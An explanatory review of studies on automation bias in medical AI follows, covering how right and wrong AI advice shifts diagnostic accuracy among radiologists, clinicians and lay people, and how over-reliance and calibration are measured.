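In the top row, the advice is dangerous unless it is very accurate. In the bottom row, almost any adviser would be worth having. The experiment is compatible with both. (The last column assumes that doctors respond to advice in the same way however often it is wrong. This is doubtful, since they would probably learn to distrust a bad system.)

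On two of the eight radiographs that Gaube and colleagues used, doctors were much more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice. Diagnosing both images correctly depended on checking places where readers often miss abnormalities, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. Because doctors often miss these abnormalities without any advice, the difference in accuracy may mostly reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than greater harm from wrong advice on such images.

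It's also unclear how often wrong advice replaced a right answer, because a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake without the advice.

### Experiments with an unassisted arm

An experiment on X-rays of the arm and hand shows that the simple comparison can be misleading. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used responses from 2021 by 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant was assigned three of 21 examinations. They first decided without help whether there was an abnormality, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw the AI's yes-or-no answer with a confidence figure. The AI was a neural network that did well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

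| | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after all advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 points |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 57.5% | −4.8 points |

Right advice helped the participants a good deal, and wrong advice probably hurt them a little. The accuracy of their final answers differed by only five points between right and wrong advice because the AI happened to fail on examinations that they found easier. The small gap therefore does not show that they mostly ignored the advice.

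Wrong advice lowered the students' accuracy from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the qualified radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. The overall loss of 4.8 points was not statistically significant. Many participants looked at the images on their phones. Participants had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them less willing to follow it.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found a larger loss of accuracy. In the study, 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients worked through nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each case included the patient's history, examination and laboratory results as well as a chest X-ray, so the study did not test image reading alone. The clinicians decided whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were contributing,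 and whether to treat each one.

They worked on the first three cases alone. In the other six, a model described in 2022 supplied a score from 0 to 100 for each condition. Three of these cases contained predictions that the researchers had classed as potentially harmful, nearly all of them wrong. One group of clinicians saw these predictions. For the other group, the system withheld them and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician, an approach known as *selective prediction*. The results for the affected conditions were:

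| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatment given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Clinicians were 12 points less accurate when they saw a wrong prediction. The drop was 10 points for physicians and 18 for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter, though the researchers treated this comparison as exploratory. Differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain much of the drop, because every column of the table covers the same kinds of predictions. But everyone did the unassisted cases first, so tiredness may have contributed. To imitate an imperfect filter, the researchers included some correct predictions, about 11%, among those classed as harmful. Truly wrong predictions may therefore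 reduce accuracy slightly more than these figures show.

A study that compares clinicians' accuracy with and without AI advice can't show how much wrong advice harms them if it reports the results for right and wrong advice together. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists classified images of lung tissue from 658 cases with and without advice from a model called PulmoFoundation, four weeks apart. The advice raised their accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%, so right advice must have helped more than any wrong advice hurt, but these totals don't separate the two effects. The pathologists also agreed with one another more often when they had the advice, which would happen whether they adopted the model's right answers or its mistakes.

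The harm also depends on which cases the AI gets wrong. If people tend to get the same cases wrong on their own, wrong advice can change few right answers. Wrong advice may do more damage when researchers write it themselves, because they can attach it to cases that doctors would otherwise have got right. But an AI system's own errors can also occur on cases that people find easier, as they did in Rainey and colleagues' experiment.

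### False alarms and missed findings

An AI can give wrong advice by marking something harmless as disease or by failing to mark disease that is there. A reader can inspect a false mark and reject it, but has no mark to inspect when the AI misses disease.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls, on 20 brain scans. The radiologists read the scans with and without a commercial tool called mdbrain, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the tool had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. The radiologists were grouped by experience, and each group of three gave 30 ratings of the wrongly marked places. The inexperienced radiologists rated 19 of the 30 as certainly free of an aneurysm without the tool, but only seven with it. The number fell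 from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced radiologists and stayed at 19 among the very experienced.

The inexperienced radiologists also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of these false marks, compared with nine without the tool. But the tool raised their sensitivity from 69% to 100%, so it isn't clear that they would be better off without it. Doctors in hospitals may also act on wrong advice they don't believe. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark even if they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences.

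Many of these radiologists trusted that the developers had optimised the software for high sensitivity and worried little about aneurysms it might miss. The experiment did not test whether this trust was safe.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wrong AI advice on reading mammograms. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with Lunit's software. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software. An eye-tracker showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second on these images, 0.44 compared with 0.47, which might mean they searched less thoroughly.

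False marks had the opposite effect from the one Kim and colleagues found. On 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm without the software, but only two did with it, although it displayed three marks with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Such low scores may have reassured readers who were already worried about the image.

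The size of these effects is doubtful because every reader worked alone first and with AI second. If the readers had become more reluctant to recall women for further tests by the second round, for whatever reason, the results could look similar. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) also notes that the readers had little experience of working with AI. They might learn to search more carefully with practice.

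It makes sense that a missing mark would make readers less vigilant. If a tool finds nearly all cancers, the absence of a mark is evidence that there is no cancer, and a sensible reader will take it into account. In this test set the software had found only 26 of 40 cancers, so readers who expected it to find more would have been too reassured by a missing mark.

The clinicians' errors were harder to defend when Jabbour and colleagues' system withheld its predictions. Before seeing any of these cases, the clinicians had to confirm that a withheld prediction meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". They still failed to give needed treatment in 42% of decisions, compared with 31% without AI. The researchers suggest that some clinicians took the missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, or that the predictions still on the screen drew attention away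 from that condition.

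## How are over-reliance and miscalibrated trust measured?

The experiments on wrong advice report its effect in different ways, so we can't compare their figures directly. Jabbour and colleagues reported a fall in accuracy, Dratsch and colleagues a gap between accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, and the study of 12 dermatologists how often the dermatologists gave up a right answer. Researchers who study reliance on AI have proposed common measures, most of which compare a reader's answers before and after the advice.

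### Four outcomes and two ratios

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed the scheme that many researchers now use. It applies to sequential experiments, where the reader answers before and after seeing the advice. If the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
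|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |

The scheme leaves out cases where the reader and the AI agree from the start. If the reader then keeps the answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the advice or on their own judgment. In tasks with more than two possible answers, it also leaves out cases where the reader and the AI give different wrong answers.

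Schemmer and colleagues build two ratios on these outcomes:

Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Relative AI reliance is the rate at which readers switched to the right answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which they rejected the AI's advice when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. The 12 dermatologists gave up a right answer in 39% of these latter cases, so their relative self-reliance was 0.61.

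Take an invented example in which a reader checks 100 radiographs for a pneumothorax:

- On 70 radiographs the reader and the AI agree at first. Both are right on 60 of them and wrong on ten.
- On 20 the reader is wrong and the AI is right. The reader switches in 12 of these, so relative AI reliance is 12/20 = 0.6.
- On ten the reader is right and the AI is wrong. The reader refuses the advice in seven of these, so relative self-reliance is 7/10 = 0.7.

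The reader corrects 12 mistakes and makes three new ones, a net gain of nine correct answers. If the reader's answers stay the same on the cases where the reader and the AI agreed, accuracy rises from 70% to 79%.

The AI alone would have scored 80%, though. To beat that, the reader has to gain more cases by rejecting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting correct advice. Here they gain seven and lose eight, so they score below the AI.

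Neither ratio means much without the other. A reader who accepts all advice has a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, and a reader who ignores all advice has the reverse. A reader who follows advice at random 30% of the time has ratios of about 0.3 and 0.7. The two ratios add up to about 1 for anyone who can't tell right advice from wrong, so their sum is a useful check on whether a reader can. In the example, the sum is 1.3.

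This check casts doubt on one of Schemmer and colleagues' own conclusions. In their experiment, 199 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the advice came without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. The researchers took the high self-reliance as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But the two figures add up to barely more than 100%. Participants switched in about 30% of cases when the advice was right and 28% when it was wrong, so they were mostly reluctant to switch.

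*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives another reason to report both ratios. Explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, so reporting only one ratio would have hidden either the benefit or the harm.

Some researchers measure "appropriate reliance" as a single percentage, which can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised this percentage by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). When an AI system is usually right, anything that makes people follow its advice more often will tend to raise this percentage.

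### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Other measures describe how often people follow the AI, whether or not it is right. The *agreement fraction* is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the reader adopts the AI's answer. In the example, the reader's final answer matches the AI's on 85 of 100 radiographs, an agreement fraction of 85%, and the reader switches in 15 of 30 initial disagreements, a switch fraction of 50%.

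For numerical answers, such as probabilities, researchers can use the *weight of advice*:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A reader who first gives a 20% chance of pneumonia, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 30% has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, a weight of 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. The measure is unstable when the first answer is close to the advice. If the reader moves from 50% to 58% after seeing advice of 52%, the weight is 4, which is hard to interpret. (Raees and Papangelis print this formula upside down in the appendix to their review, and also misprint the one for relative self-reliance.)

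A good reader and a good AI system will often agree independently, so high agreement does not show over-reliance. The reader in the example agreed with the AI on 70% of radiographs before seeing its advice.

Even when we know how accurate the AI is, the agreement fraction is a poor measure of decision quality. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that is right in seven of ten yes-or-no cases and a person who follows its advice in seven, so the agreement fraction is 70%. The person gets all ten cases right if they follow all the correct advice and reject all the wrong advice, but only four if they follow all three pieces of wrong advice and reject three correct ones.

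If an AI system is right 70% of the time, someone who follows it in every case will be right more often than someone who follows it in 70% of cases picked at random. The second person will be right only 58% of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

### Which measures do researchers use?

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in 2026, the following numbers used each measure:

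| Measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |
| Weight of advice | 1 |

These counts probably overstate how careful the field is, because the reviewers excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Of the 22 studies, 20 tested people without relevant expertise. Researchers have used Schemmer and colleagues' ratios beyond hotel reviews, but often with similar participants. For example, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, used them with 46 lay people who had to distinguish between colds, influenza and dengue based on lists of symptoms.

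Researchers also disagree about what "over-reliance" means. Ten of the studies used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts every case where the reader ends up with the AI's wrong answer, regardless of the reader's first answer. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The remaining two used a scheme in which even a switch from a wrong answer to a right one counts as "beneficial over-reliance". The review's appendix gives yet another formula, which divides the reader's harmful switches by all initial disagreements with the AI.

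For the reader in the example, the definitions give very different results:

| What counts as over-reliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers, out of all cases with wrong advice | 13/20 | 65% |
| Harmful switches, out of cases where the reader was right and the AI wrong | 3/10 | 30% |
| Harmful switches, out of all initial disagreements | 3/30 | 10% |

The 65% includes ten radiographs that the reader had already got wrong without help, so it is a poor measure of the harm the advice caused. It may still be the only measure available when readers see the advice from the start.

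### Measuring calibration

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated reader is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 of them will be right. Calibration matters for reliance because readers who know which of their answers are likely to be wrong can better judge when to take advice.

The simplest measure is average confidence minus accuracy. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, calculated it for the 227 radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. The radiologists had given probabilities, so Martin treated the probability of the more likely answer as their confidence. For example, a radiologist who assigns a 20% chance to a pleural effusion is 80% confident that there is none.

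The average can hide large errors that cancel out. Here is an invented reader with 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 20 points too low |
| 90% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 20 points too high |

Average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the gap is zero, although the reader's confidence is wrong by 20 points in every case. The *expected calibration error* avoids this by sorting the answers into groups by confidence and averaging the size of the gaps:

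Expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − accuracy|)

For this reader it is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points.

Calibration error takes many answers to measure reliably. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, calculated it for a skin-cancer classifier whose advice they showed to lay people. Adjusting the classifier's probabilities to better match its actual performance reduced the error from 0.11 to 0.06. But they had only 50 test images in ten groups, and with about five images per group, a single image can shift a group's result by 20 percentage points. Such noise makes even a perfectly calibrated reader or model look somewhat miscalibrated.

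The choice of measure can affect a study's conclusions. Martin found that radiologists with a smaller gap between average confidence and accuracy gained more from AI advice than equally accurate colleagues (p = 0.026). The association was no longer statistically significant when calibration was measured by expected calibration error in ten groups (p = 0.238). But the two estimates differed less than the p-values suggest, at 0.49 and 0.36 percentage points of extra accuracy per standard deviation of calibration.

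Researchers can also correlate confidence with correctness, scoring each answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. This measures whether people are more confident when they are right. For the reader in the table, the correlation is slightly negative (about −0.12) because the confident answers are right slightly less often than the hesitant ones.

The correlation between confidence and correctness does not depend on the overall level of confidence. For example, a reader might be right 60% of the time, with 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% confidence in every wrong one. The correlation would be a perfect 1, but the reader would be badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 86%. They would still know exactly when to take advice if they realised that 80% confidence meant they were wrong.

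We can measure the calibration of trust in a similar way, by comparing how often readers think the AI is right with how often it is. Someone who expects an AI system to be right in 95% of cases trusts it too much if it is right in only 80%. They may still reject its advice on a particular image, so believing the system is accurate is different from relying on it.

### Trust questionnaires and behaviour

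Many researchers ask people whether they trust the AI. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements, such as "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale. The average rating was almost the same for people who saw only the advice (4.45) and those who also saw which words had influenced it (4.40). But relative AI reliance was 29.6% in the first group and 38.9% in the second, a difference that did not show up in the trust ratings.

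People's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system predict, to some extent, how often they followed its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between the two, which explains about 18% of the variation between people. The ratings are therefore informative but a poor substitute for observing behaviour. Ratings and behaviour also differed among Gaube and colleagues' radiologists, who rated advice lower when they thought it came from AI but were no less influenced by it.

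Schoeffer and colleagues point out that trust is an attitude towards a whole system, while reliance also depends on factors such as time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence. A doctor can therefore rely on advice without trusting it. For example, two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study would follow up marks they doubted.

A more basic problem is that high trust isn't necessarily good. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more followed more of both its right and wrong advice. Researchers have also measured indirect signs of reliance, such as how quickly people accept a suggestion or how long they look at it, but these don't show whether the reliance was justified either.

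### Comparing readers with an ideal decision-maker

The four outcomes depend on hindsight, so even a sensible decision to follow a usually correct AI system counts as over-reliance when the AI turns out to be wrong.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information: the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice. This ideal decision-maker also knows how often the person and the AI are right on each kind of case, and chooses whichever answer has the better expected result.

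Suppose that 20 of the 30 disagreements in the pneumothorax example involve blurred radiographs, and that the AI is right about 18 of them. The other ten involve sharp radiographs, and the reader is right about eight of them. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on the blurred images and the reader on the sharp ones:

| Strategy | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Reader's first answers | 70 |
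| Reader's final answers | 79 |
| AI alone | 80 |
| Ideal choices, but following the AI in only 15 disagreements | 82 |
| Ideal choices without this limit | 86 |

The reader falls seven cases short of the ideal. Guo and colleagues would split this shortfall into two parts. Four cases are lost because the reader followed the AI in 15 disagreements when 20 would have been best (*reliance loss*), and three because the reader followed it in the wrong disagreements (*discrimination loss*). To compare studies, they divide both losses by the difference between the ideal score and the score of whichever does better alone, the reader or the AI, here 86 − 80 = 6.

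By Guo and colleagues' standard, the reader under-relies on the AI, following it in 50% of disagreements when 67% would be ideal. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that people over-rely when they agree with the AI more often than it is right. By that rule the same reader over-relies, agreeing with the AI 85% of the time when it is right only 80% of the time. Guo and colleagues' standard is more useful here because this reader would do better by following the AI on every blurred image.

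Even the ideal decision-maker accepts wrong advice about two blurred images and rejects correct advice about two sharp ones. Their scores are 0.9 for relative AI reliance and 0.8 for relative self-reliance, so it would be unfair to expect a human reader to score 1 on either measure.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments, none of them on medical images. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. Participants did follow its advice too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Misjudging when to follow it did far more harm. If the same is true of radiologists, general advice to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would not help much, and they would need better ways to recognise its mistakes.

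In another of the experiments, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of both barely beat the AI alone. Such an experiment provides little evidence about whether people and AI complement each other. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study had slightly more room to improve on the AI, but the best combination of their answers and the AI's would still have been only slightly better than the AI alone.

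The ideal is hard to estimate for real images because they don't come sorted into blurred and sharp. Treating every image as unique makes the estimate too high, because the imaginary decision-maker then effectively knows all the answers. Grouping similar images together loses information and makes the estimate too low. Guo and colleagues calculated the ideal both ways and reached the same conclusions.

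A large shortfall also doesn't prove that readers were careless. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) acknowledges that this kind of analysis measures what an ideal decision-maker could achieve. A radiologist who has never learned how the AI performs on blurred images can't match that.

In later work, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure how much a piece of information could add to decisions that people already make:

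Value of the information = best result using the decisions and the information − best result using the decisions alone

In the example, the reader's first answers yield 70 correct classifications. Adding the AI's advice makes 80 possible, so the advice is worth ten cases. Knowing which images are blurred is worth another six. A value near zero would mean that the information is useless or that the reader has already used it. The researchers demonstrated the method on chest X-rays, where it can help identify information in an AI system's output that radiologists' judgments lack.

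### Limits of the ratios

Both ratios require people to give a first answer without AI. Giving that answer can make them less willing to follow the advice, as it did with the veterinary radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the low relative AI reliance in their experiment. The ratios may therefore overstate how independent readers would be in normal use.

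Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting the reader's first answer instead, using a model built from people's unaided decisions. This would not disturb the reader's work, but some predictions would be wrong, and the researchers would then record changes of answer that never happened.

Leaving out cases where the reader and the AI initially agree is a more serious problem for medicine. In the example, both were wrong about ten radiographs. Without the AI's support, the reader might have looked again or asked a colleague, so the advice may have kept the reader from correcting a mistake. Neither ratio includes this possible harm. Asking readers for their confidence before and after the advice, as Cao and colleagues did, can at least show whether the AI made them surer of their mistakes.

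The ratios can also be based on very few cases. If an AI system is right about 95 of 100 images, relative self-reliance depends on five images at most, and fewer if the reader also gets some of those wrong. With four images, rejecting the AI's wrong advice on one more raises the ratio by 25 percentage points.

Researchers can get more cases for measuring over-reliance by including more of the AI's errors. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that classified 86% of hotel reviews correctly, but they chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. People who notice so many errors may become more sceptical of the AI than they would be in normal use.

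Finally, the ratios give equal weight to a missed cancer and a false alarm. Researchers can calculate the ratios separately for diseased and healthy cases, but each ratio is then based on even fewer cases.

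## What does AI advice do for readers with no medical training?

People can photograph a mole with their phone and ask an AI system about it without involving a doctor. In experiments that imitate this, AI advice makes untrained people more accurate on average, mainly because the AI is much better at the task than they are. They also follow a good deal of wrong advice, and a written explanation seems to make them follow advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. These experiments used skin photographs, so they are only indirect evidence about chest radiographs.

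### Melanoma or harmless mole?

In the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 people with no medical background, recruited online in spring 2024. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The preprint's main results for lay people match those given for the published version in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

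Participants first studied a checklist of warning signs for melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border, and practised on two examples. Each then sorted 12 photographs into melanomas and nevi (ordinary moles). The photographs were split evenly between the two, and half of the 12 showed dark skin.

The advice came from an image classifier the researchers had trained, with an AUROC of 0.93. They chose the photographs so that the classifier was right about exactly ten of each person's 12, which is close to its normal accuracy. Every participant saw its prediction and its confidence. Some saw nothing more, while others also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the prediction, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short text by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that can describe images.

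A classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers gave it to GPT-4V and told it to explain that diagnosis to a lay person. When the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V wrote reasons for a wrong diagnosis.

About half of the participants answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. They would have scored 83.3% by copying the AI every time.

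Almost all of the improvement came from harmless moles. Accuracy on these rose by 11.1 percentage points, while accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5, which could easily be chance. The advice therefore reduced false alarms (higher specificity) but did not clearly help people find more melanomas (sensitivity). If one photograph in 20 showed a melanoma, the same two effects would raise overall accuracy by about 10.6 points, even though people would still miss about as many melanomas as before.

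The researchers had trained the classifier to be about equally accurate on light and dark skin. They report that its advice narrowed the gap between participants' accuracy on the two skin tones from 3.2 points to 1.7. But the change was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that such advice makes people's judgments fairer.

### When do the gains outweigh the losses?

The average improvement combines a gain when the AI was right with a loss when it was wrong:

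Net effect = AI accuracy × gain when right − AI error rate × loss when wrong

For the written explanations, this gives 10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1, or about 7.7 points. The AI accuracy at which the net effect is zero is the break-even point:

Break-even accuracy = loss / (gain + loss)

| What participants saw | Change when AI right | Change when AI wrong | Net effect, calculated | Net effect, observed | Break-even accuracy |
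|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.7 | +4.8 | 63% |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 | +5.5 | 62% |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +6.3 | 61% |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +7.7 | 61% |

The calculated and observed effects have to agree, apart from rounding, because every participant saw ten right predictions and two wrong ones. The formula is useful because it lets us estimate the effect at other levels of AI accuracy. The written explanations would raise participants' accuracy by about 3 points if the AI were right in 70% of cases, but lower it by about 4 points if the AI were right in half.

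This assumes that the gain and the loss don't depend on the AI's accuracy, which is as doubtful here as it was for the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study.

Compared with the bare prediction, written explanations increased both the gain from correct advice and the loss from wrong advice by roughly half, so the break-even point hardly changed. By the same calculation, they lead to higher average accuracy than the bare prediction whenever the AI is right in more than about 58% of cases. Any AI worth consulting would be that accurate. Someone who cares only about average accuracy should therefore prefer the written explanations, despite the larger losses.

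These estimates are rough, however, because each of the eight combinations of explanation and reading order had about 78 people, and each person saw only two wrong predictions. The 95% confidence interval for the extra loss from written explanations, compared with the bare prediction, runs from 13.7 points worse to 1.3 points better. There is somewhat stronger evidence that the explanations widened the overall gap between right and wrong advice (p = 0.035).

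Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, points out that wrong advice hurt people more than right advice helped them, according to Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. This is true case by case, but we should expect it even from people who treat all advice alike. Suppose someone is right in a share *u* of cases without advice. When they disagree with the AI, they switch to its answer in a share *s* of cases, whether it is right or wrong. Then:

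- Gain when the AI is right = (1 − u) × s
- Loss when the AI is wrong = u × s
- Break-even accuracy = u × s / s = u

A reader who is right 70% of the time gives 70 correct answers in every 100 images that wrong advice could change, and only 30 incorrect ones that right advice could fix. If readers can't tell right advice from wrong, they benefit only from an AI that is more accurate than they are.

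The break-even points in Xu and colleagues' experiment were a little lower than the participants' own accuracy of 69.7%. This may be because participants could sometimes recognise wrong advice, or because the AI made its mistakes on photographs that people also found difficult.

A smaller experiment found no sign of such an ability. Cao and colleagues showed 15 skin photographs, three of them showing melanomas, to 50 people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer. Their AI classified 12 correctly. Participants classified 53% correctly on their own and 67% with the advice, again less than the 80% they would have achieved by copying the AI.

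Readers with no medical training followed wrong AI advice about as readily as right advice. They disagreed with the AI at first in half of all cases. When the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer in 46 of 86 disagreements (53%). When it was right, the published totals imply that they switched in about 150 of 289 (52%). Right advice raised their accuracy by about 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 31, so the AI would have to be right about 55% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. That is close to the readers' own accuracy of 53%.

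These participants had something to contribute, since 86% of them recognised a melanoma that the AI had confidently called benign. Their main weakness was excessive caution. Although the researchers had told them that cancer was fairly rare, they initially called 59% of cases cancer, and 91% of their initial errors were false alarms. This fits the larger experiment, where the advice helped mainly with harmless moles. For a worried person at home, AI advice would probably prevent some unnecessary visits to a doctor, but its main danger is false reassurance about a melanoma.

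### Why were the written explanations persuasive?

Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V's texts rarely described features that weren't there and more often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the classifier had called an unusual-looking harmless mole a melanoma, and the text cited the mismatch between its two halves. Participants had just studied a checklist that included asymmetry, so this must have sounded like a good reason.

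Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but the explanations were poor, people gained about 12 points more from the texts than from the heatmaps, and about 9 more than from the similar images. When the AI was right and the explanations were good, there was no clear difference. Poor texts may have helped more because they still read like arguments, whereas poor heatmaps confuse people. But the dermatologists agreed only moderately in their ratings, so the division into good and poor explanations is unreliable.

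When the AI was wrong, participants made more mistakes with written explanations than with the other kinds of advice, and their confidence matched their accuracy less well.

The instructions to GPT-4V probably made its texts more persuasive than they needed to be. The researchers told it to be as brief as possible, follow the same checklist that participants had learned, skip any sign without visual evidence, and list only criteria it was certain of. The instructions did not let it disagree with the classifier or mention evidence against the diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

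Columbia DBMI relates the findings to patients who arrive at an appointment convinced by a chatbot. The experiment is relevant to them, but it didn't test a chatbot that makes its own diagnosis and answers questions. A current model's answers might convey doubt where GPT-4V's could not, but they might also include more persuasive arguments for its mistakes.

### Who defers to the AI, and does the order matter?

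Xu and colleagues call a participant "deferential" if their final answers were correct only on cases that the AI also got right. Before seeing the advice, deferential participants were right in 65.8% of cases, and the others in 72.5%. The researchers conclude that the people who most need help are also the most easily misled.

That may well be true, but their definition partly guarantees this result. Someone who would have misclassified both of the cases the AI got wrong anyway counts as deferential, even if they never changed an answer. This would happen by chance 16% of the time for a person who is right on 60% of such cases, but only 4% of the time for a person who is right on 80%. With only two wrong predictions per person, the label is also weak evidence about any individual, as with the "susceptible" doctors in Gaube and colleagues' experiment.

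Half of the participants saw the advice together with the photograph instead of answering first. They then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. Their final accuracy differed by only 0.5 points from that of participants who answered first (p = 0.65).

The share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the advice came first. After the researchers controlled for age, experience and other characteristics, the difference was not statistically significant for any form of explanation. Seeing the advice first may well make people more deferential, but this experiment is only weak evidence that it does. If the AI is usually right, more deference would do little harm to average accuracy, because people would follow more correct advice as well as more incorrect advice.

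The difference was larger among the physicians in the same study. With written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first, and Columbia DBMI quotes the lead author describing this deference as particularly strong. But each group had only about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to roughly four people. It was not significant either (p = 0.15).

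### Physicians and medical students in the same study

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, with help from an autocomplete list of 445 diseases. The main conditions were atopic dermatitis (eczema), pityriasis rosea (a common, harmless rash), Lyme disease and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a rare cancer). The advice came from a different classifier, whose balanced accuracy on these four conditions was only 48%, but the researchers selected photographs so that the classifier would be right about 79% of the time. The physicians would probably have gained less from its advice on unselected photographs.

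Without advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. The advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The share of cases in which any of their three diagnoses was right rose more, from 16.1% to about 60%.

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that physicians resisted bad advice, and the lead author explains in Zewe's article that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it. This is plausible, but the physicians had very few correct diagnoses to begin with, and switching from one wrong diagnosis to another would not have lowered their accuracy.

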